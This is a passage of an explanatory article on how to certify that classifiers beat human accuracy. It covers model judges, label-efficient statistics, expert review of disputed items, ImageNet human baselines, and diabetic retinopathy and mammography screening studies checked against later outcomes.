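Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible factor for real judges. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, and stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 judged which of two chatbots had given the better answer, and experts' majority votes served as the true labels. The factor came close to two for some of the six chatbots but never reached it. Stronger judges have appeared since, but the theorem still applies when they judge classifiers as accurate as themselves.

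Judges that give probabilities can save more true labels. The researchers used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer on MMLU instead of a yes-or-no mark. This raised the factor to slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate. They also proved that the limit for prediction-powered inference rises in proportion to the judge's improvement. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the classifier could give a factor of up to four.

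The most promising way around this limit is a task that is easier to judge than to do. A radiologist might confirm a tumour that a program has pointed out, even if they couldn't have found it alone. Having plenty of data to train a specialised judge could also help. Dividing the items into groups may help too if the judge is better than the classifier in some of them, but this rarely happened on MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below two in each of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

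Another option is to accept some bias to reduce random error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, and restricted the error rates to ranges that were plausible given the human-labelled sample. This lowered the mean squared error by up to roughly 9%, or roughly 30% when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest. However, a lower average error does not guarantee that a certificate holds with its stated confidence, and a biased estimate can make it less likely to hold.

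### A judge's error rates depend on the classifier

Prediction-powered inference needs new true labels for every classifier. An older correction from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, seems to avoid this cost. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it marks as right) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it marks as wrong):

accuracy = (average judge mark + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

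Researchers can't reliably measure these rates on one classifier and reuse them for the next, because specificity depends on which items the classifier gets wrong. In the table above, specificity is 90% if the errors are independent and zero if the judge errs wherever the classifier does. Suppose a researcher measures both rates at 90% on an older classifier and reuses them for the classifier in the first row. The formula gives (0.95 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 106%, and a researcher who rounded this down to 100% would report a perfect classifier.

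Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure on real data. Two model judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But with the same error rates applied to both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimates put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 points behind with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

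Tuned prediction-powered inference, with true labels for each model, correctly found Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true figure. An unbiased method can still be far off on a particular sample. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, because a low value or a large difference between models is a warning. But the lack of a warning proves little. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the check found no clear difference, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

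The only real advantage of the Rogan–Gladen formula is that it can reuse error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the formula's estimate has higher variance than even the untuned prediction-powered estimate when both use correct labels for the same model.

### When judge marks can reveal the judge's bias

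Collecting more judge marks often adds no information about the judge's bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied model judges that choose the better of two answers and may prefer elaborate wording. In the usual statistical model, an answer's chance of winning depends on its quality plus a bonus for elaboration. Raising the quality of every elaborate answer by some amount and lowering the bonus by the same amount leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so we cannot tell from the choices whether elaborate answers win because they are better or because the judge favors elaboration.

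The researchers measured, in nats, how much evidence the judges' choices contained about the size of the bonus. One nat means that the data are about 2.7 times as likely under one bonus size as under another. The choices contained 0.0000 nats in all 48 sets of comparisons, and making the sets 26 times larger did not change this.

Corrections for such a bias therefore rest on an assumption, usually that elaboration and quality are unrelated. In SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, where length was a poor guide to quality, a correction fitted with human labels raised the judge's agreement with people's choices from 58% to 86%.

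Xu, Zeng and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to apply the correction only if the corrected marks agree with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected marks do. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. With 40 trusted labels, the rule applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

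The other solution is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Since both versions have the same quality, any consistent preference must be bias. With 40 pieces of content, this design yielded 172.7 nats of evidence about the bonus. *BayesJudge* (2026) similarly notes that showing each pair of answers in both orders reveals a preference for the first or second position, while showing only one order mixes that preference with quality.

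Researchers could test a judge of film reviews for bias by writing the same opinion plainly and sarcastically. A different label for each version would reveal a bias, even if the researchers didn't know how common sarcasm is. But this works only for biases that someone has thought to test for, and a judge who misunderstands both versions will look consistent. A random sample of true labels also captures the effect of biases that nobody has thought of.

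### Labels from people who can only rule an answer out

For some tasks, no single person can supply the true label. A cardiologist may rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from such ruled-out answers alone.

Suppose each item has *K* options and a specialist has ruled out one wrong option, chosen at random. A classifier that is right never picks the ruled-out option. One that is wrong picks it with probability 1/(*K* − 1), since its answer is one of *K* − 1 wrong options. Therefore:

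accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × share of items on which the classifier picks the ruled-out option

If a classifier picks the ruled-out answer on 50 of 1,000 four-option items, its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%. The standard error is 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for 1,000 true labels. With *K* options, it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy ruled-out answers to match the precision of one true label. That is about 3.4 here, and 71 for a classifier that is right 20% of the time on items with 16 options.

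The formula assumes that each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. If specialists could choose, they would probably reject the most absurd option, which the classifier would rarely pick, so the formula would overestimate the classifier's accuracy. Yin and colleagues prevent this by choosing an option at random and asking the specialist responsible for it whether it is the answer. A "no" rules the option out, and a "yes", which should come from one question in *K*, supplies the true label. With four options, 1,000 questions would yield about 250 true labels and 750 ruled-out answers. Combining the estimates from these two groups, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a standard error of 1.6 points in the example above.

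Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers. GPT-5 nano was right on 92.7% of the full set of MedQA medical exam questions, and estimates from three samples of 300 ruled-out answers had the same average. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the three estimates averaged 77.0%, against 78.0% on the full set, but had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Adding ruled-out answers to 300 true labels reduced the typical standard error on MMLU-Pro from 2.4 to 1.8 points.

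In these tests, the researchers generated the ruled-out answers from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the tests confirm the arithmetic but not the reliability of specialists. Specialists' mistakes matter because the formula multiplies every match by *K* − 1. If specialists had wrongly ruled out the true answer on 1% of the items in the four-option example, the estimate would have fallen from 85% to 82.6%.

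That error would make a certificate harder to obtain. Wrongly accepting an option is more dangerous if the classifier also chooses it, because the classifier's mistake then counts as a right answer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and point to variants of the method for such cases. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which classification tasks already have.

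### One label on many items, or several on fewer

Researchers with only fallible annotators must decide whether to collect several labels per item and take the majority, or label more items once each. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is better for identifying the more accurate of two binary classifiers.

Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time and the budget covers 3,000 labels. The majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time, which makes the stronger classifier's lead in measured score about 1.32 times as large as it is with single labels. But labeling three times as many items once each reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger improvement.

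The proof applies to large budgets. For smaller ones, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no convincing exception. They assume that annotators are more likely to be right than wrong on every item the two classifiers disagree about, and that label errors do not favour the worse classifier. A classifier that has learned the annotators' mistakes can violate the second assumption. Taking a majority vote may then help if the mistakes are random, but not on items that mislead annotators.

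*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports spreading labels out for a different purpose, predicting how a whole panel will vote. In simulations on real labels, spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer at all 15 budget settings, significantly at 14. Across three collections of conversations labelled for emotion, a first extra label on an item improved the predictions 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as a second. But *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that more labels per item were an efficient way to reach statistically significant results when the measure accounted for how people's ratings varied, which a single label can't show.

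The agreement bounds also need several labels per item, because the ceiling comes from how much annotators agree with one another. Even if the ceiling came from another source, one label per item would not be enough to certify a perfect classifier, because its floor would only equal the average annotator's accuracy. One label per item can be enough to show that one classifier is better than another, but not that either is better than people.

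Dorner and Hardt say their advice does not apply to estimating a classifier's exact accuracy or to cases where the items themselves are expensive. They also recommend collecting several labels per item on a small initial sample, to find ambiguous instructions and unsuitable annotators, before moving to single labels. For a certificate, that initial sample is also a good place to use the true labels that check the floor's assumption.

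## Expert re-examination of disputed cases

Experts can determine whether a classifier is more accurate than a particular person, and by how much, by finding the true labels of only the test items on which the two disagree. When both give the same answer, either both are right or both are wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference between their accuracies.

### How few items need a verdict

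Suppose a classifier and a person label the same random sample. Only the classifier is right on 4% of items, and only the person is right on 2%. The classifier is therefore two percentage points more accurate, however many of the other 94% they both get right.

To find how large the sample must be, score each item +1 if only the classifier is right, −1 if only the person is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the lead, 0.02. The variance of a single score is 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0596, so its standard deviation is 0.244. A test at one-sided 5% significance rejects a tie if the average is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test (80% power), the true lead must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Therefore:

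number of items = (2.487 × 0.244 / 0.02)² ≈ 920

The classifier and the person disagree on about 6% of these, so the experts need to examine only about 55. On average they would side with the classifier 37 times and with the person 18 times. Even a 35 to 20 split would be fairly convincing, because a fair coin tossed 55 times gives 35 or more heads only about 3% of the time. With more than two categories, the experts will also examine some items on which the classifier and the person gave different wrong answers, and these count for neither.

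Expert re-examination of disputed cases cuts the number of true labels needed about seventeenfold. Using a judge weaker than the classifier can at most halve that number, but this limit applies to measuring a single classifier's accuracy.

Shared errors can make the agreement bounds certify the wrong classifier, but they cancel out when experts re-examine the disputed cases. In the first example of a false certificate, the classifier was 75% accurate and the average annotator 78%. Experts who settled their disputes would find that only the annotator was right on 6.75% of items and only the classifier on 3.75%, a difference that matches the classifier's true three-point deficit.

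The method can't measure absolute accuracy, because nobody checks the agreed answers. In the example with 920 items, counting every agreed answer as right would put the classifier's accuracy at 98% and the person's at 96%. If both give the same wrong answer on 5% of items, the real figures are 93% and 91%. The classifier still leads by two points, but it makes seven errors for every nine the person makes, rather than half as many, as it first appeared.

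### One annotator's score becomes "human-level"

The best-known claim of this kind concerns ImageNet, whose standard test has 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. In the annual contest, a classifier could name five categories for each image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which none of the five matched the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared GoogLeNet, that year's winning classifier, with two human annotators. The first had practised on 500 images and the second on 100.

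| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,352 | 219 |
| Only the annotator right | 72 | 8 |
| Only GoogLeNet right | 46 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 7 |
| Total images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's error | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The widely quoted human error of 5.1% is the first annotator's score. GoogLeNet made more errors than that annotator but far fewer than the second. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. So whether a machine had surpassed humans in 2014 depended largely on how long the human had practised.

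The researchers compared the first annotator's error rate with GoogLeNet's as if they came from separate samples, and got a one-sided p-value of 0.022. A test on only the 118 disputed images gives about 0.01, because it ignores variation in how many images both got right or both got wrong.

In early 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, describing it as the first published result to surpass human performance on this test. This was 0.16 points below the human error of 5.1%, but the standard error of a human figure based on 1,500 images is nearly 0.6 points. The researchers cautioned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. A 2026 textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, still gives the error of "a trained human" as about 5%, and credits a later classifier, ResNet, with beating it first.

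In all these comparisons, an answer counted as right if it matched ImageNet's own label. As *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) explains, the dataset's builders searched the internet for pictures of a category and asked annotators whether each picture contained it. Every image got one label, however many objects it showed. Allowing five guesses partly made up for this, but it also let a classifier name all five of ImageNet's turtle categories and be marked right on any turtle.

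### A fairer contest in 2020

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) replaced each image's single label with expert judgments. Three experts reviewed every distinct answer that 72 classifiers had given for 40,683 images and marked each answer correct or incorrect, so an image could have several correct labels. Five of the researchers then trained on other images, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories, and labelled 2,000 images with one guess per image. Half of these images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that closely copied the original procedure.

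On the ImageNet images, the best of five people was right 97.3% of the time and the best classifier 95.5%. Their 95% confidence intervals overlapped, but a paired test gave a p-value of 0.037. The classifier scored higher than two of the five people. On ImageNetV2 its accuracy dropped to 89.6%, below all five, whose scores changed by no more than a percentage point. Shankar and colleagues also found that the five people were three to nine percentage points more accurate than the classifiers of early 2015, so the first announcements of superhuman accuracy were premature.

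The initial review covered only answers that classifiers had given. A correct answer that only a person gave would have counted as wrong, so the researchers also reviewed the people's answers. They hid each participant's own answers and mixed in answers from classifiers so that reviewers would not know whose answer they were judging. This second review added labels to 531 of the 2,000 images.

The five people who wrote the guide also took the test and judged the answers, so any misunderstanding they all shared would still have counted as correct.

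### Re-examining only the classifier's mistakes

By 2022 the best classifiers made so few apparent mistakes that people could inspect every one. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier, ViT-3B, made on the roughly 20,000 ImageNet images with expert verdicts. The five researchers decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, because the answer was correct or debatable or the original label was faulty. ViT-3B's measured accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

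The panel had to research some images before reaching a verdict. For example, ViT-3B labelled a yellow car a taxi, though nothing about the car besides its colour indicated that it was one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of taxis of the same model in that city.

Vasudevan and colleagues then used the corrected labels to compare ViT-3B and a second classifier, Greedy Soups, with the best person from the 2020 study. They made the comparison on the 1,000 images that person had labelled.

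| | All images | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

ViT-3B leads by four images, which could easily be luck. Greedy Soups leads by 12, with 14 errors to the person's 26. If none of those errors were on the same images, a lead at least that large would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and less often if some were. Both leads come from the images of organisms. Both classifiers still made mistakes that hardly any person would make, such as labeling pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The panel rated about 40% of ViT-3B's remaining errors as major.

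The review favoured the classifiers. The panel re-examined their rejected answers but did not give the person's rejected answers the same attention. It also did not check images on which the classifiers had repeated a wrong label, as Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge, and a review that omits them can only lower a classifier's error count.

The panel could also see the classifier's answer and how confident it was, and even a moderate bias towards that answer can create a false lead. Suppose the classifier and the person are equally accurate, each alone being right on 3% of items. If the panel wrongly sides with the classifier in a third of the cases where the person was right, the classifier appears to lead by 4% to 2%, the same lead as in the example with 920 items. Random mistakes by the panel are less dangerous because they shrink a real lead. With two categories, a panel that decides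 10% of disputes wrongly would reduce a two-point lead to 1.6 points.

A safer procedure is to show experts both answers in random order, without saying which came from the classifier. But hiding the source doesn't help if the experts make the same mistakes as the classifier. The film-review imitator and an average annotator disagree on 22 reviews out of 100. The imitator is right on 18, and the annotator is right on the other four, which are sarcastic. Experts who also mistake sarcasm for praise would judge the imitator right on all 22, raising its measured lead from 14 points to 22.

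### Relabelling ImageNet with help from models

Recent relabelling projects deliberately show annotators models' answers, because people overlook categories in a list of 1,000. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled 625 ImageNet categories while showing annotators the top 20 predictions for each image. The researchers admit that this may have biased the labels but say it prevented many omissions.

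Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, extended the work to all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images had more than one correct label. The researchers behind the 2014 comparison found wrong labels on 0.3% of their images, but they inspected only those that the annotator or GoogLeNet got wrong.

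Volkov and colleagues also report that annotators reconsidered a set of hard images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. This suggests that the model was about as reliable as trained annotators on those images. It could also mean that the annotators deferred to the model, and the researchers warn that predictions may influence people even when the source is anonymous.

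The new labels can also be used to test whether classifiers copy errors in the original labels. On 4,150 images, Volkov and colleagues rejected the original label and supplied at least one other. Their published accuracies imply that EVA-02, the most accurate classifier they tested, gave a correct label on 34% of these images and repeated the rejected one on at least 33%. The real share of repeats is probably higher, because the 33% assumes that on images with several correct labels, EVA-02's correct answers always matched the original label. The floor in the agreement method is valid only if a classifier corrects wrong labels at least as often as it repeats them, which EVA-02 probably didn't do. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, was right on 44% of the same images, although it was much less accurate overall.

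Relabelling can miss errors that models share with the original labels. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), one earlier project accepted an original label without human review whenever six chosen classifiers all agreed with it. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) looks for errors in MMLU by having a GPT model re-answer the questions that two models both got wrong. This takes little effort, but it misses any wrong label that either of those two models reproduced.

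### Three eye specialists before and after discussion

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale. The specialists first graded alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

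After discussion, the three specialists agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Each specialist working alone had caught only 74% to 82% of them. A majority vote without discussion would have caught 88% and missed 25 cases.

Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority grades of three general ophthalmologists, and the two differed on 193 photographs. The most common cause of disagreement, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20%, graders confused real damage with artefacts such as dust on the lens. People looking at the same artefact tend to make the same mistake, so adding more votes may not correct it.

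The choice of reference standard also changed the classifiers' measured accuracy. Each figure below is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen photograph with moderate or worse disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without it.

| Reference standard | Original classifier | Original with sharper images | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
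| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Scoring against the consensus instead of the majority vote lowered the original classifier's score but not the final one's, so the gap between them grew from 3.4 points to 4.4. The effect was larger for detecting even mild disease. Sharper images seemed to add only about one point when scored against the majority vote, but about three points (from 0.952 to 0.984) against the consensus.

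Krause and colleagues concluded that their final classifier was roughly on a par with individual specialists, though it made different kinds of errors. They had set it to miss as few cases as possible, and it missed only six of the 210 while raising 123 false alarms. One of the specialists missed about 53 cases and raised about 14 false alarms. The specialist had higher true accuracy, with about 67 errors to the classifier's 129, but a screening programme might well prefer the classifier. The comparison also somewhat favours the specialists, because they helped to set the consensus against which they were graded.

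### A reference standard that sees more than the classifier

Discussion can't reveal damage that the photographs don't show. Krause and colleagues point out that detecting macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, generally requires stereoscopic photographs or optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that measures the thickness of the retina.

The trial of IDx-DR, a classifier that detects retinopathy without a doctor, used both. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, analysed 819 patients from ten primary care practices. Clinic staff with four hours of training took two ordinary photographs of each eye for the classifier. Certified photographers then took OCT scans and stereoscopic photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina. Readers at a specialist centre graded these scans and photographs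 without knowing the classifier's output.

IDx-DR caught 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. An almost identical version had caught 97% in a laboratory study whose reference standard came from the same photographs that the classifier saw. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the richer reference imaging, and partly to lower-quality images taken by clinic staff and a less selected group of patients. Errors hidden by the laboratory standard therefore can't account for the whole ten-point drop.

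OCT also confirmed oedema at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, only six of whom the human readers had identified from the stereoscopic photographs. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19. This doesn't prove that it detected the swelling, because it reports only whether a patient has more than mild disease of any kind, and some of these patients may have had other signs. But if the photographs had been the only standard, a correct alarm about one of the 13 patients whose oedema the readers missed could have counted as false.

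The trial led the US Food and Drug Administration to authorise IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI it had allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the result. But the trial did not show that IDx-DR was better than doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it against fixed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and no doctor examined the same patients under ordinary clinical conditions. They cite earlier studies of different patients, in which ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases against the same grading standard. A claim of superiority would have required doctors to examine the trial's patients, and the reading centre could then have settled disagreements between the doctors and IDx-DR.

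Later trials have kept the reading centre as the standard. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) compared another classifier with expert readers in three studies of more than 1,200 patients. The successor to IDx-DR, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, uses one photograph per eye from a handheld camera, which covers even less of the retina than the original's images did. For some diseases, a biopsy or a later examination can give a firmer answer than any image.

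### Weak human baselines

Even perfect verdicts on the disputed cases mean little if the human compared with the classifier was hurried, untrained or badly paid. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how two well-known language benchmarks had arrived at their human scores.

On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems outscored people on six. But on almost every task the systems answered the full test set, while people answered only a small part of it, often 100 items. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, people scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. A human score of 89% on 100 items has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the systems' lead is barely larger than that error. For most tasks the human score was a majority vote, but for one it was the average of individual annotators'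 scores, which is usually easier to beat.

The workers who set the human score on one reading task earned $3.60 an hour. On another, where the pay is unknown, human error was 18.2%, and some labels were plainly faulty. For one question about what changes an object's motion, the dataset labels "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful person cannot tell which of the two is labelled true, while a system may pick up accidental patterns in the data that predict the label.

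On the first version of SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, the human score measured how closely one worker's answers matched those of other workers, who had been advised to complete five questions in two minutes. The best system's 8.3-point lead over that score therefore doesn't show that it understood the passages better than a careful reader would.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but added that these flaws don't show that people are better either. Models have improved enormously since that study, but reporting of human baselines has not kept up. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and language. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those gave the time people had to answer.

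Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, offer a checklist for running and reporting human baseline studies. A workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), applies their framework to 113 existing baselines and identifies shortcomings in their methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how the human test differed from the model's.

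Declerck and colleagues also want benchmark creators to publish each person's answers. Anyone could then compare a new classifier with the same people on the same items, and send the disputed items to experts.

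## Outcomes that reveal the truth later

A biopsy, a later diagnosis or a recorded event can reveal an item's true label without anyone reading the classifier's input again. This is the strongest check on a claim of better-than-human accuracy, because a tissue sample can expose a mistake that people and the classifier both made in reading a scan. Breast screening programmes can make this check because they invite the same women back every two or three years and can trace the cancers that appear in between. Manheim had doubted that anyone would go back a year later to check whether a model had been right about a tumour no radiologist could see.

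### Mammograms checked against later cancers

In European screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. If the mammogram looks suspicious, they recall the woman for more tests, which may include a biopsy. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer a reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer the reader clears.

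McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google classifier on old mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the US. They compared its results with the radiologists' original decisions. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of a UK screening or 27 months of a US one. The classifier's sensitivity was 2.7 percentage points higher than that of the first UK reader, and its specificity was 1.2 points higher. Its sensitivity was 9.4 points higher than that of US radiologists, who usually read alone, and its specificity was 5.7 points higher. It was only non-inferior to the final decision of the UK's double reading, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

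A weakness of these comparisons is that radiologists decided who had a biopsy. When only the classifier flags a cancer, nobody investigates, and the cancer enters the records only if it is diagnosed later. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion verification bias.

Suppose 100 women at a screening have cancer. Radiologists recall 70 of them, and biopsies confirm cancer in all 70. The classifier flags 60 of those 70, plus 18 of the 30 that the radiologists missed. During follow-up, 10 of the 30 missed cancers are diagnosed, including 6 that the classifier had flagged.

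| Cancers that count | Radiologists' sensitivity | Classifier's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Only those found at screening | 70 of 70 (100%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Those found at screening or during follow-up | 70 of 80 (88%) | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| All | 70 of 100 (70%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

The classifier is better, but a study with this follow-up would rank it below the radiologists and count 12 of its correct alarms as false. The bias favours whoever chose the women for biopsy, so McKinney and colleagues' study probably understated the classifier's lead.

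Danish records show the same pattern. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 screenings with two years of follow-up. The researchers set one version of a classifier to match the first readers' overall sensitivity. It flagged fewer of the cancers found at screening than the first readers did (1,166 versus 1,252), but more of the cancers that appeared between screenings (126 versus 39). It also raised roughly 6,000 apparent false alarms, some of which may have been cancers that surfaced after the two years.

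### Longer follow-up finds more of the misses

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a newer version of the Google classifier on mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next routine screening.

| How the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the classifier had flagged |
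|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The classifier's sensitivity is 91% or 54%, depending on which cancers are counted. The first readers' sensitivity was 43.7% on the full list. If only cancers found at the original screening were counted, the programme's own final decisions would have had 100% sensitivity by definition.

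Long follow-up has the opposite weakness. A cancer diagnosed three years later may have been absent or invisible at the original screening, so the classifier could get credit for a lucky false alarm. Luck explains only a small part of the result, because the classifier flagged about 6% of women who stayed free of cancer but 25% of those whose cancer appeared later. When it flagged a cancer that was diagnosed between screenings, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time and the exact lesion 58%.

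The classifier's sensitivity was also higher than that of the programme's final decisions, and its specificity was non-inferior within a margin of five points. But that margin is wide when nearly all women are healthy. The classifier's specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2% for the first reader. It raised about 1,000 more false alarms than the first reader and found about 200 more cancers. In total, it made about 7,400 errors and the first reader about 6,600.

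The first reader therefore has the higher true accuracy, at 94.3% to 93.6%. A program that never recalled anyone would beat both, at 98.3%. A certificate for screening has to report sensitivity and specificity separately, or assign a weight to each kind of error.

For women attending their first screening, the classifier would have recalled fewer than the first reader (7.1% versus 11.8%), and it found more cancers (10.0 versus 9.2 per 1,000 women), though the difference in cancers found was not quite statistically significant. The classifier uses only the current images, whereas radiologists can normally compare them with earlier ones. At a first screening there are no earlier images, so the classifier and the radiologist have much the same information, as the clinicians and formulas did in Meehl's comparisons.

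Other classifiers have done less well. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a classifier set to the first reader's specificity of 97.6% had a sensitivity of 68.3%, compared with 68.6% for the reader. A classifier that matches a first reader is still much less sensitive than two readers together. In the Danish programme, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, sensitivity was 63.7% for the first reader and 73.9% for double reading. Some of that difference is verification bias, because double reading determined which women had biopsies.

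### A randomised trial of radiologists with AI

Retrospective studies can only estimate what would have happened if someone had acted on a classifier's alarms, but in a randomised trial people do act on them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, AI first rated the risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with AI marking suspicious areas.

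Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

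Interval cancers are a good outcome for this purpose because they come to light whatever the screening radiologists concluded. But they are rare, and at these rates a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction at the usual 5% significance level.

The improvement in sensitivity comes mostly from cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers followed, for totals of about 420 and 355 known cancers. Random assignment should have produced nearly equal numbers, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the control group probably contained dozens of undetected cancers. If it had 420 in total, the sensitivity of ordinary double reading was about 62%, not 74%.

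Some of the additional cancers may be growing so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. Labelling them as cancer is correct, but finding them doesn't help the patient. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers and not in cancers still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring. Later screening rounds should help show whether this is so, because cancers that grow will turn up in the control group.

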